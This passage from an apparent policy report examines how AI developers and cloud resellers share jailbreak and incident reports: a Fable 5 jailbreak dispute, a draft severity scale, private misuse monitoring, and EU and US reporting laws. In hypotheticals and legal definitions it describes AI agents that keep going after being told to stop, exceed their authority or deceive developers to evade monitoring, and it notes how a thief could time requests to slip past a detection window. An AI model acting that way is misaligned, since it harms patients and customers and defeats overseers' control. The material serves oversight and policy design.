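Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor, saying on 12 June that Fable had identified only a few simple, already known weaknesses. After testing the examples from Amazon's report on other models, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same weaknesses. In one case, Fable had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

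Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after reviewing Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. According to Kahn, she also argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem without making the model less useful to people defending their systems. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

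The administration disagreed about the risk and Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as the same kind of threat because none matched Mythos. On that view, what Amazon had extracted in its tests mattered less than what someone else might extract from the same underlying model.

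Anthropic's comparison with other models is the strongest public evidence on the question, and it suggests that the answers Amazon obtained were not very dangerous. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the examples in the report, so the comparison doesn't show how much a skilled attacker could have obtained with the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while the government has given no detailed public case for its view. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested on 26 June.

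Anthropic eventually changed the safeguards. By the company's own figures, the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same weaknesses, so the change may make little difference to someone who only wants to find those weaknesses.

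### The severity scale

After the withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It hoped that developers and governments could then agree more quickly on which findings were urgent. The early draft that Anthropic published after restoring Fable 5 scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
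|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | Even experts can work much faster |
| Breadth | Works on one narrow target | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist work to find, or the finder keeps it secret | Already public or very easy to find |

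The scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the provisional level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

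Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

By that logic, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right, since several other models could do the same work. An official who believed the technique could reach abilities found only in Mythos would give it a higher score. Using the scale would at least have made it clear that the two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain. But the draft has no rule for who decides if Amazon and Anthropic give different scores.

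The scale also covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers leave out most fraud, so the scale would not cover a fraud gang that used a model to write letters from an invented bank. It also would not cover a model that swaps the day and month in a hospital's appointments, because nobody has bypassed a safeguard.

### Response times and the reporting programme

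Anthropic's promise about response times is vague. It says it will begin putting preliminary protections in place "immediately" after confirming that a jailbreak is in the most severe category, such as one that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banks. It sets no deadline for confirming the severity, and none for less serious findings. It also promised a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

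Amazon described these promises in stronger terms. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, referred in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* to Anthropic's "commitments and SLAs" for reported problems. An SLA, or service-level agreement, normally sets measurable targets, such as a reply within four hours. Anthropic's post contains no such figures. Herzog may have been using the term loosely, or Anthropic may have given Amazon more precise targets privately.

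Outside researchers can now submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that many companies use to receive security reports. A researcher at a small host or a router can therefore report a finding even without a contact at Anthropic. Submission is voluntary, and the programme is for cybersecurity jailbreaks, so a complaint about wrong dates would not belong there.

None of these measures requires a reseller to report anything to Anthropic. The scale grades a jailbreak after someone has reported it, and Anthropic's promised response times apply only to reports it receives. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show officials its threat reports before publication. It did not announce any similar promise by Amazon, Microsoft or Google to notify Anthropic.

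CNAS proposed that the government create a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from several developers, judge its severity and coordinate information across agencies. With this process in June, officials might have learned within days whether Fable was unusual. But the proposal does not require whoever finds a jailbreak to tell the developer, so a cloud company could still go to the government first.

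### What the published contracts require

A contract can require customers to report a problem, allow a host to act on one, or require the host to inform the developer. The published terms for Claude on Bedrock, which AWS reproduces in the version of 18 August 2025, are an agreement between Anthropic and the customer and do only some of these things.

Besides reporting compromised accounts, customers must tell Anthropic if someone floods their account with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) in a way that might harm the service. They have no similar duty to report faults in the model. Feedback is at the customer's "sole discretion", and customers are responsible for checking Claude's answers. The freight company could therefore find fifty customs forms with swapped dates, correct them and tell no one. If it complained to Amazon, which bills it, the complaint would reach Anthropic only if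 Amazon forwarded it.

The terms also allow Anthropic to suspend a Bedrock customer who breaks its rules or puts the service at risk. Since Amazon runs the service, Anthropic would presumably need Amazon's help to do so. Amazon can also suspend customers and give Anthropic usage information, but it does not have to do either. If Amazon closed the fraud gang's Bedrock account without telling Anthropic, the gang could continue its fraud through a direct Anthropic account.

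Amazon is not a party to the agreement between Anthropic and the customer, so that agreement can't show what Amazon owes Anthropic. The AWS Service Terms can't either, because they are between Amazon and its customers. A duty to inform Anthropic would normally be in the contract under which Amazon sells Claude.

The table shows the same gap with other resellers. It covers contracts and company documentation, but not duties the law may impose.

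| Service | What customers must do | What the host or router may do | Must it inform the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Answer Anthropic's questions about use; report stolen accounts (August 2025) | Suspend customers; give Anthropic usage information without content (June 2026) | No published duty; private terms unknown |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Allow data sharing with Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (November 2026) | Store and review prompts for the most capable models (July 2026) | No published duty; private terms unknown |
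| OpenAI models on Azure | Fix confirmed abuse or risk suspension (April 2026) | Review flagged content; suspend customers (April 2026) | No published duty; private terms unknown |
| OpenRouter | Answer OpenRouter's questions about whether they follow a model's rules (August 2026) | Suspend customers, including at a developer's request (August 2026) | No published duty; private terms unknown |

### What the private agreements might contain

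Anthropic can attach safety conditions to the sale of its models, as it does for Covered Models. Amazon enforces the retention and review rules on Bedrock, so the two companies must have some understanding about them. That understanding could also include a requirement such as reporting jailbreaks within a day, but it is not known whether it does.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 gives a partial view of its dealings with the cloud providers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing came with 33 exhibits, and describes details such as Google's funding terms and a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. Press coverage has concentrated on money, computing capacity and voting rights, and does not settle whether any of the contracts requires anyone to share safety information.

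The April 2026 announcement reproduced in Zawya's *Amazon and Anthropic expand strategic collaboration* is similar. It describes investment, chips and how customers will get access to Claude. One would not expect a press release to mention a clause on reporting jailbreaks, so this one is weak evidence of whether such a clause exists.

The filing does show that Amazon can't use a board seat to warn Anthropic. Amazon's shares have no votes, and it has neither a director nor an observer on the board, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon has to pass on warnings through the commercial relationship or through contacts between the companies' security teams. Those contacts exist, since Herzog says that Amazon's testers worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections.

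Anthropic would also find it hard to punish Amazon for staying silent. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon has reason to keep the relationship healthy too, because more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on its cloud in April. Both companies may prefer an informal call between engineers to a formal duty that could lead to a legal dispute.

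But their interests do not always coincide. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dependence on a few partners could "give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Reuters, and that the cloud companies could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times. When Amazon finds a flaw in Claude, it is judging a competitor's product that it also sells and partly owns. There is no good evidence that rivalry influenced Amazon's decision in June, and the withdrawal also cost Amazon sales. But if resellers had a written duty to tell the developer at the same time as the government, their motives would matter less.

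What Microsoft's private agreement with OpenAI requires is also unknown, and so is what Google's requires with Anthropic.

A duty to report what a reseller finds in its own tests would be fairly simple to write, because the reseller owns the prompts and doesn't need customers' consent. Extending the duty to problems found in customer traffic would take more care, because either the reports would have to leave out prompts and outputs or Amazon would have to change what it has promised its customers.

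## Monitoring systems that keep the records with the customer

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that searches a customer's past requests for patterns of misuse. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic calls its system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In both, the customer can hold the prompts and outputs, and the developer receives alerts but its staff cannot read the content. Either system could catch a thief who uses one company's stolen login over several days. But neither announcement describes a way to connect requests from different customers or different clouds, and the alerts would not cover most ordinary faults.

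### The dispute of August 2026

The companies disagreed in public about whether the developer had to hold the records itself. Since June, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 had overridden some customers' zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a risk report in which Anthropic admitted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also expected the rule to hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but kept it because it considered checks on single requests insufficient. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* dates the risk report to August. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have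 exposed its private questions.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that eligible customers would keep zero data retention. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, which many organisations could not accept. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was working on its own system, and Anthropic announced it on 1 September. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* treats OpenAI's move as the competitive risk that Anthropic had predicted.

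Anthropic and OpenAI both believe that some serious risks appear only across several requests, so someone has to store earlier requests in some form. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research made this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, they differed over how much raw content a developer needs in addition to an alert. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI was content to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer.

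Anthropic has since moved close to OpenAI's position. It still requires customers to keep 30 days of prompts and outputs, but lets them store this content in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's system also depends on stored content. In both products, "zero retention" now means that the customer stores the content and the developer keeps none of it.

Content in a customer's storage can still be stolen or demanded by a court. In the New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers because it had never held their data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed, as of September, whether a court could reach customer-held logs in a case against the developer.

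### A stolen login under Private Safety Processing

Suppose a thief has stolen the freight company's API key for OpenAI. On Monday the thief asks GPT-6 Astra how the customs system checks passwords. On Tuesday the thief asks for a script that tests many logins, and on Wednesday for help sorting a list of staff accounts. The company's own IT department might ask for any of these. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a similar example of requests that individually look like ordinary research but suggest a cyberattack when someone reads them together.

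OpenAI's existing checks examine each request alone, so they might let all three pass. With Private Safety Processing, the prompts and answers go into storage that the freight company controls. An automated system reads the related requests together and detects the pattern. The freight company gets the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity, perhaps "cyberattack, high". The freight company looks up the requests in its own records, finds that someone used the key at three in the morning, and cancels the key.

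OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to restrict the account, but it may have to make that decision from two labels. If the freight company had been testing its own security, it could appeal and choose to show OpenAI some of the requests. To prove its innocence, a customer may therefore have to give up some of the privacy it chose the system for.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. A version of its developer documentation written after 24 September cites an appendix of the paper and a separate guide for setting up the system. The documentation lists two forms of Private Safety Processing. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires the customer to provide storage. With "Private Retention", OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages.

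OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention for particular models by giving written notice that those models are no longer eligible for ZDR. Under Private Retention, its staff review stored content only if the law requires it. That exception may mainly concern suspected images of child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under ZDR. If OpenAI considers it necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose Safety Retention, a third arrangement that lets its staff read content flagged by its classifiers. OpenAI has kept a right to human review similar to the one customers disliked in Anthropic's June rule, but it applies only to specific customers and flagged content.

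Private Retention may also store too little for pattern detection. OpenAI says in its notes on one API that it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests, and that the same policy applies to its main Responses API. The thief's requests look ordinary, so they would probably be logged only if they were sampled. If OpenAI sampled one request in twenty and the thief sent ten, there would be only about a 9% chance that the log contained at least two of them to compare.

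### The same login under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If the thief uses Claude Fable 5.2 instead, Anthropic's classifiers check each request as it arrives. The prompts and answers then go to storage in the freight company's cloud account, where the company can encrypt them with its own keys and log every access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

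Anthropic's detection software searches a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the software runs occasional 15-minute scans. It is unclear whether each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not given the length of the window. If it were seven days, a thief could wait eight days between steps so that no two steps fell within the same window.

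When the software finds a pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the report lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. An analyst at the freight company uses the IDs to find the conversations in the company's storage, recognises the theft and cancels the key. The company then reports back to Anthropic. On the Claude Platform, it must respond within seven calendar days. A thief could do a lot in a week, so the system works best for companies with someone watching for alerts.

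Anthropic learns more from this process than it suggested at first. In September, Anthropic said that flags would go directly to customers and did not mention receiving any itself. In November, Turow said that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. From the monitoring metadata and the customer's report, Anthropic can probably tell what kind of misuse the software suspected and whether the customer agreed.

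On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, however, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, and Help Net Security reports that all the data stays in the provider's environment. Turow did not say whether Anthropic's alert is an exception. If it is not, Amazon might learn about the stolen login without Anthropic finding out.

Both designs work best when the customer is honest. If the customer were the fraud gang, the alert would warn the gang that someone had noticed. This should be rare, because a newly opened account is unlikely to qualify for either system and would stay under the developer's usual retention rules. But a dishonest employee on a customer's security team could dismiss an alert about their own requests, and the developer would have no transcript to check the explanation against.

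### Availability in December 2026

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after private tests with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. According to Abdullahi, the beta excludes uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers and the session data of Claude Managed Agents. Some of the behaviour that Anthropic wants to detect comes from agents on long tasks, so the excluded records may contain part of the evidence. The beta also excludes workspaces set up for health data under US law, so many hospitals cannot use it.

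OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August. Its later documentation describes the system as an option for approved customers, without giving the number who use it. OpenAI announced it for customers of its own API and did not mention GPT models sold through Azure, Bedrock or Google Cloud. A freight company that buys GPT from Microsoft therefore can't assume it has this monitoring.

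| | Private Safety Processing with customer storage | Private Safety Processing with OpenAI storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's cloud account |
| Who operates the detection | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic; Amazon on Bedrock; Google on its managed service |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or outputs |
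| What the developer receives | Category and severity | Category and severity | An alert and metadata; unclear for Bedrock and Google |
| Status in early December 2026 | Documented for approved customers | Documented for customers whom OpenAI notifies | Public beta for eligible customers |

Some customers do not have to choose yet, because they can still use the Fable models under the temporary ZDR arrangement. Anthropic limits this to customers' internal applications and may withdraw it, for instance after misuse. The arrangement on Bedrock does not name Fable 5.2, although Anthropic's list includes that model. The Bedrock arrangement ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves a bank there 38 days from the start of the public beta to prepare. After that, the bank will presumably have to adopt the new system, let Amazon keep its content for up to 30 days, or stop using these models.

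### Can customers trust the software?

Even if a developer promises that its employees cannot see content, its software may still be able to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses this difference, because the software has to decrypt prompts to scan them, wherever they are stored. In September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Gogia considers such systems entirely feasible but thinks verifying that they work as described is harder.

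One possible answer is confidential computing, which runs a program in a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect. With remote attestation, the hardware also produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running. The freight company's key system could check this statement and release the key only to a version of the scanner that the company, or an auditor it trusts, has approved.

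Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these methods can support safety checks without making human access routine. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Updates are difficult because each new version of the scanner needs a new approval, and attackers constantly change their methods. According to Metz, OpenAI is also running early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts from the company while its model answers them.

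A recent case at OpenRouter shows why customers might want more than a written promise. After researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent through undisclosed third parties, OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero data retention (ZDR) list, Abdullahi reports.

### Two customers or two clouds

Suppose the fraud gang has stolen logins from the freight company and a bank. It uses the freight company's logins to write letters from an invented bank, and the real bank's logins to build a web form with the invented bank's name on it. Each company's storage contains half of the evidence, encrypted with a different key.

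OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks its system should address, and Anthropic says that effective detection must correlate data across accounts. They may mean several accounts belonging to one customer. Neither announcement explains how the software would compare two customers' records. The software could in principle compute a fingerprint of each suspicious request in the customer's storage and send only the fingerprints to a central system. But the fingerprints would leave the customer's control, and the customer would want to know what they could reveal.

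The alerts alone are too vague for OpenAI to tell whether the same gang is behind two of them. If 5,000 customers used the system and each set off one fraud alert a year, OpenAI would receive about 14 a day, so two arriving on the same day would not be evidence of a link.

A single customer using two clouds has a better chance of detecting the thief. If the thief uses the freight company's access to Claude on both Bedrock and Google Cloud, the company can feed the Safety Cases from both into its security monitoring system and compare them, even though Amazon and Google each run the safeguards in their own environment. The company also holds the content from both clouds, so it can search all of it for the thief's phrases even if only one cloud raised an alert. Amazon, Google and Anthropic can't do that.

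Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents on different clouds, models and applications as one environment (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I*, 2026). Few companies have tools that make this easy, and van der Hout does not think the industry has fully solved the problem.

### Could alerts reveal a shared fault?

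Neither system looks for wrong dates, so an alert category would not reveal that Claude had started to swap days and months. Both do look for more dangerous faults. OpenAI's example is an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, and Anthropic's software can flag an agent that breaks into an internal database. If the model itself causes this behaviour, it could occur at many customers.

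Suppose a model update makes agents slightly more likely to exceed their authority, and in one week 40 companies each receive one alert about it. Each company would probably treat its alert as an isolated incident. If the developer received all 40 alerts, and normally received ten a week, it would have good reason to suspect the update, even without reading any prompts.

The category would have to be narrow, however, because the 40 alerts could come from 40 unrelated problems if the label were as broad as "agent misbehaviour". The developer would also have to rule out a change in its own detection software, since a more sensitive scanner produces more alerts from the same behaviour. To find the cause, it would then have to ask some of the 40 companies for transcripts.

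Neither company promises in its announcement to count alerts for this purpose. If Amazon and Google keep the alerts from their own services, Anthropic's total would also be incomplete. Of the 40 alerts, 20 might go to Anthropic, 12 to Amazon and 8 to Google.

### Adding up counts without revealing them

Companies could use secure aggregation to learn their combined total without showing each other their figures. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its count and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel out in the total.

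Suppose Anthropic has received 7 complaints about wrong dates, Amazon 2 and Google 4. They do arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000.

| Company | Complaints | Masks | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | + 500 (shared with Amazon), + 210 (shared with Google) | 717 |
| Amazon | 2 | − 500 (shared with Anthropic), + 330 (shared with Google) | 832 |
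| Google | 4 | − 210 (shared with Anthropic), − 330 (shared with Amazon) | 464 |

The figures add up to 2,013. Dividing by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 13, which is the correct number of complaints. Whoever collects the figures learns nothing about Amazon's real count from its 832, because any count could have produced that figure with different masks. The companies could repeat the procedure for their session totals and then calculate a failure rate.

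The total does not show which host has the most failures, but each company can subtract its own count and compare itself with the rest. In the earlier example of five companies, the largest could usually tell a shared fault from a local one this way.

The method has some weaknesses. With only two companies, each can work out the other's count by subtracting its own from the total, and in a larger group, all the members but one can pool their counts to work out the last one's. If a company drops out after agreeing on its masks, the total is meaningless unless the others can remove those masks. A company that reports 300 failures by mistake also makes the total wrong, and secrecy makes the mistake harder to trace.

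Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions secure aggregation in its announcement, and there appears to be no public example of AI companies using it for safety signals. The arithmetic is simple, so the main obstacles are probably agreeing on what to count and persuading companies to take part.

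## What the law requires developers and resellers to report

The main AI incident laws, in the EU, California and New York, do not make companies share safety records with each other. They require the company that trained a model to report certain incidents to the government, though New York's requirement does not start until 1 January 2027. None of the three appears to require a cloud host to tell the developer about a problem, and the developer's reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of it. European law on medical devices does require distributors to forward complaints to the manufacturer. A similar duty for AI hosts could be worthwhile if it covered only serious harm, but differences between hosts and distributors make it harder to design.

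### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The provider of such a model, normally its developer, must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) states that the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones.

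The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 does not set a number of days. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give deadlines that depend on the harm:

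| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must also report an incident if it suspects that its model was involved and the link is reasonably likely. The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the victims, the model and the chain of events. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

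Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its signatories, but not Moonshot AI. Article 55 would still apply to any Moonshot model with systemic risk on the EU market, but Moonshot has not committed to the Code's deadlines. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* (2025) found that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so even signatories have some room for interpretation.

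Developers have even more freedom in how they find out about incidents. They must monitor their models inside their own products. For use elsewhere, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering reporting forms and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers must also check outside sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases.

The Code also requires developers to tell downstream companies, users and other third parties about direct channels for reporting to the developer or the authorities, "if available". That qualification weakens the duty, because a developer without such a channel could argue that it need not create one. A hospital that buys a GPT model from Microsoft may also never see a notice that OpenAI posts for its own customers.

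Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires a cloud host to tell the developer about incidents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code as developers, so their commitments cover their own models, not the ones they resell. A host could have its own duties if it changed a model so much that the law treated the host as the provider, but ordinary hosting would not make it one.

Samwald and colleagues warn in the Code's introduction that information leading up to an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of it. They add that cooperation with licensees and downstream companies may involve agreements to share information. OpenAI could cite that passage when asking Amazon for a reporting clause, but Amazon could still refuse.

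The AI Act has a separate reporting duty, in Article 73, for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers this duty but not Article 55. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to inform the system's provider immediately of a serious incident. This is close to the missing duty, but the report goes to the maker of the recruitment software, which may have bought its model through a router. The Act does not clearly require that company to pass the report on to the model's developer.

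### Three patients in Europe

Suppose hospitals in Germany, France and Spain use the same GPT model to book appointments. The German hospital buys it from Microsoft, the French one from Amazon and the Spanish one from Google, and each cloud company hosts the model itself. At each hospital, a doctor orders an urgent heart scan for 04/03, meaning 4 March, but the model books it for 3 April, and the patient becomes seriously ill while waiting. Each hospital complains to its own cloud company, so each company knows of only one case.

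OpenAI is the company that must report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Because the patients' health was harmed, it has 15 days to report, starting when someone tells it about the harm. If all three hosts keep the complaints to themselves, OpenAI has nothing to report and no one learns that there were three cases. If only Microsoft passes on its complaint, OpenAI and the AI Office learn of one case.

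Now suppose OpenAI hears about the German patient on 2 April, the French one on 10 April and the Spanish one on 25 April. Its first report is due by 17 April. The Code lets developers combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period, so that report could cover the first two patients. OpenAI could report the third separately by 10 May. Both OpenAI and the AI Office would then know about all three and have good reason to suspect the model.

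OpenAI might still struggle to find the cause. If the German hospital made the booking on 10 February and traced the harm to it on 1 April, 50 days would have passed, and none of the three hosts is likely to keep an ordinary prompt that long. The original prompts might then exist only in the hospitals' own logs.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Tam's *United States* (November 2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law's reporting requirement applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that only hosts such a model does not qualify. Amazon might become a frontier developer by training a large enough model, but it would then have to report only incidents involving "its" frontier models.

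The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

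A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

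The words "single incident" could matter when a fault appears on several clouds. If AI agents on three clouds carried out similar cyberattacks that each did $400 million of damage, the total would be $1.2 billion. The law doesn't specify whether this would be one incident or three. If a regulator counted three, none would reach the damage threshold.

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

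New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, including a 72-hour deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

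The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. This leaves less time for an internal investigation than California's 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

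### The same fault in the United States

If the three hospitals were in the United States, neither state's law would require anyone to report the swapped dates. A booking error is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense, and it does not fit any of the catastrophic risks. This would be true even if 60 patients were injured, because the number of victims matters only if the model also did one of the things on the list.

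The result could be different if an AI agent ignored its operators. Suppose each hospital uses a GPT agent to manage medication orders. Staff tell the agent to stop, but it continues, and a patient receives a harmful dose. This probably counts as loss of control causing bodily injury, although neither law defines loss of control. OpenAI would have to report the incident to California within 15 days and, from January 2027, to New York within 72 hours. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would not have to report it to either state or to OpenAI.

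OpenAI and both states learn of one patient if only one host informs OpenAI, and of three if all three hosts do. The hospitals and cloud companies could also report directly, since both laws let members of the public do so. Each state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

Even with three reports on file, an official could miss the connection between them. Both laws require the reporting form to cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but neither lists the model version or the host. If one hospital described "a medication error" and another "an agent that would not stop", the official might have little reason to compare the reports.

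Both states may pass reports to other government bodies, which would help if incidents were spread across the country. The states must also publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A summary might show that loss-of-control incidents had risen, but it would probably appear too late to help anyone fix the model.

New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. OpenAI could blame Amazon's serving software, but it might need Amazon's records to prove it, and the law gives OpenAI no right to see them. New York's new office may add reporting requirements, and the law lists "sharing plans and protocols" as one possibility. The office could perhaps ask developers how they collect reports from resellers, but it is less clear that it could require anything of the resellers themselves.

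| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Must the host tell the developer? | Three wrong appointments | Three agents that ignored orders to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No | Reportable once the developer knows | Reportable once the developer knows |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | No | Not reportable | Probably reportable once the developer knows |
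| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Not reportable | Probably reportable once the developer knows |

Contracts could add reporting duties that these laws leave out. Tam advises companies that work with AI developers to review their contracts for new safety and reporting obligations. A developer with a 72-hour reporting deadline has an obvious reason to want its resellers to notify it sooner, for example within 24 hours.

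### Federal proposals

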